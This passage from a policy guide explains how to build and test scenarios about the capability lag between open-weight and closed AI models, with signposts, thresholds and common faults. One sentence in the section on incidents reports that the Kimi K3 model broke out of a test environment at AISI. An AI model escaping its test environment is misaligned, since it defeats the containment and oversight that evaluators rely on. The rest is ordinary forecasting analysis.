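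Staying two months behind would take about 59 to 67 per cent of the leader's spending, and a dozen developers couldn't afford that. The Cheap Copies scenario therefore works only if the leaked methods cut the cost of replication drastically. A leak of one model's weights wouldn't be enough, because it would close the gap only briefly.

People who download a model also need chips to run it. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Alibaba's largest planned models would take up 10 to 20 terabytes. Criminals in the Cheap Copies scenario would therefore have to rent computing power, steal it or wait for a smaller version. A writer who wants them to run the model at home should add several months to the lag.

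A lag may also change after an incident. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at AISI, and that China's top economic planner said in early November that it was speeding up new safety standards. Three years of regular attacks in Steady Catch-up would create much more pressure to restrict releases. The outline needs a reason for Beijing to resist that pressure, such as the influence Beijing gains when other countries build on Chinese models. Cheap Copies avoids much of this problem because the short lag begins only in 2029 and governments are already responding by the end of that year.

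Writers can easily count the same event under two axes. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, Rakuten AI 3.0 received government funding and launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, but its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. A writer who recorded DeepSeek's release as diffusion and then added Japan to the list of AI powers because of Rakuten's model would count one release twice. The four outlines avoid this by separating countries that can build a frontier model from those that can only run one.

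The ministry's contracts in the Fast Catch-up scenario also need checking. When the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, it took two weeks to exempt "certain trusted partners", according to the National Law Review. A ministry outside the United States should therefore keep an open-weight model ready as a substitute, even if it is 15 points worse.

### Signposts and thresholds

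The Government Office for Science advises users to ask what they would need to measure to know which future they are moving towards. Each signpost below has a date, a threshold set by judgement and a public source.

| Scenario | Signpost | Date | Public source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases Stop | China's final export rules omit automatic licences for open-source releases | By 30 June 2027 | China's Ministry of Commerce |
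| Releases Stop | No Chinese developer has published a model of at least 2 trillion parameters for six months | 31 December 2028 | Hugging Face |
| Releases Stop | The general lag is at least 10 months | 31 December 2028 | Epoch AI |
| Steady Catch-up | The best closed model has gained 10 to 20 index points in a year | 31 December 2027 | Epoch AI |
| Steady Catch-up | The general lag is 4 to 8 months | 31 December 2028 | Epoch AI |
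| Fast Catch-up | The best closed model has gained at least 25 index points in a year | 31 December 2027 | Epoch AI |
| Fast Catch-up | The lag on narrow cyber tasks is 4 to 8 months | 31 December 2028 | AISI |
| Cheap Copies | An open-weight model matches a closed one within three months, using under a tenth of its training computation | By 30 June 2029 | Epoch AI |
| Cheap Copies | Two successive open-weight models match the best closed model within three months on private tests | By 31 December 2029 | CAISI |

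A gain of 25 points in 2027 would count against Steady Catch-up. The other three scenarios all assume the faster pace, so the ministry would need to know the lag to tell them apart.

The first Chinese signpost is still undecided. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) described the rules as a proposal on 3 December. The registration system has no precedent in earlier revisions of the export list, and ChinaTalk interprets it as a way for Beijing to collect data before deciding what to license. The 2-trillion threshold comes from the same proposal.

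Before adopting a threshold, the writer should check that current models don't already meet it. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, although it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh as much computation and scored only 1.8 points lower, but it appeared nearly six months later. It would nearly have met a threshold based on computation alone in January 2026, but the three-month condition rules it out.

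The choice of test matters as much as the alarm threshold. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison using 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. If the ministry set the threshold at seven months without naming the test, two analysts could disagree on the same day about whether the lag had crossed it.

### How one new measurement would change the set

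Under Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months for cyber capability, defenders would be two to three months short, so the estimate wouldn't change the ministry's plans. At eight months, defenders would still be a month short. The writer would update the gaps and dates but could keep all four scenarios.

Suppose, however, that Epoch AI measured a general lag of ten months in spring 2027. The gaps in the middle row of the first table would rise to 12.5 and 25 points, and defenders would finish with a month to spare. The preparations for Steady Catch-up would then be nearly the same as those for Releases Stop. If tests by AISI and CAISI confirmed the result, the writer could use ten months as the new middle value and keep the six-month lag in a separate branch, in which open-weight developers catch up again.

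The ministry should be slower to change its spending than its scenarios. One month is a small margin, and open-weight developers could erase it with their next release. The slowest hospitals would still be exposed. Better evidence about installation times could matter just as much, because even a six-month lag would be long enough if defences took five months to install instead of nine.

### Common faults

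Most faults in a set like this are visible in the wording:

- One lag covers every skill. The text says that open models are "six months behind" but names no test. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, argues that a single distance hides which capabilities open models have matched.
- A change has no starting value. In the British Open Frontier scenario, the gap has "narrowed significantly" by 2030. An annex puts the current lag at around three months, so it can't have narrowed by more than that.
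- A model has no publisher. The text announces that "a powerful open model appears in 2028" without naming a developer or giving it a reason to release the weights.
- The lag never reacts. A major attack fills a paragraph, but the next model arrives on schedule and under the same rules.
- Everyone who downloads a model becomes a power. The list of leading countries grows after each release, although none of the new ones has the chips to train a successor.
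- Each lag has only one outcome. If every scenario with a short lag ends in disaster, the reader can't tell whether the lag or weak defences caused it. The four outlines above share this fault. A second version of Cheap Copies, in which defenders need only one month, would correct it.
- A signpost can't fail. "Growing concern about open models" has no date or threshold, so a reader can find evidence for it in any year.
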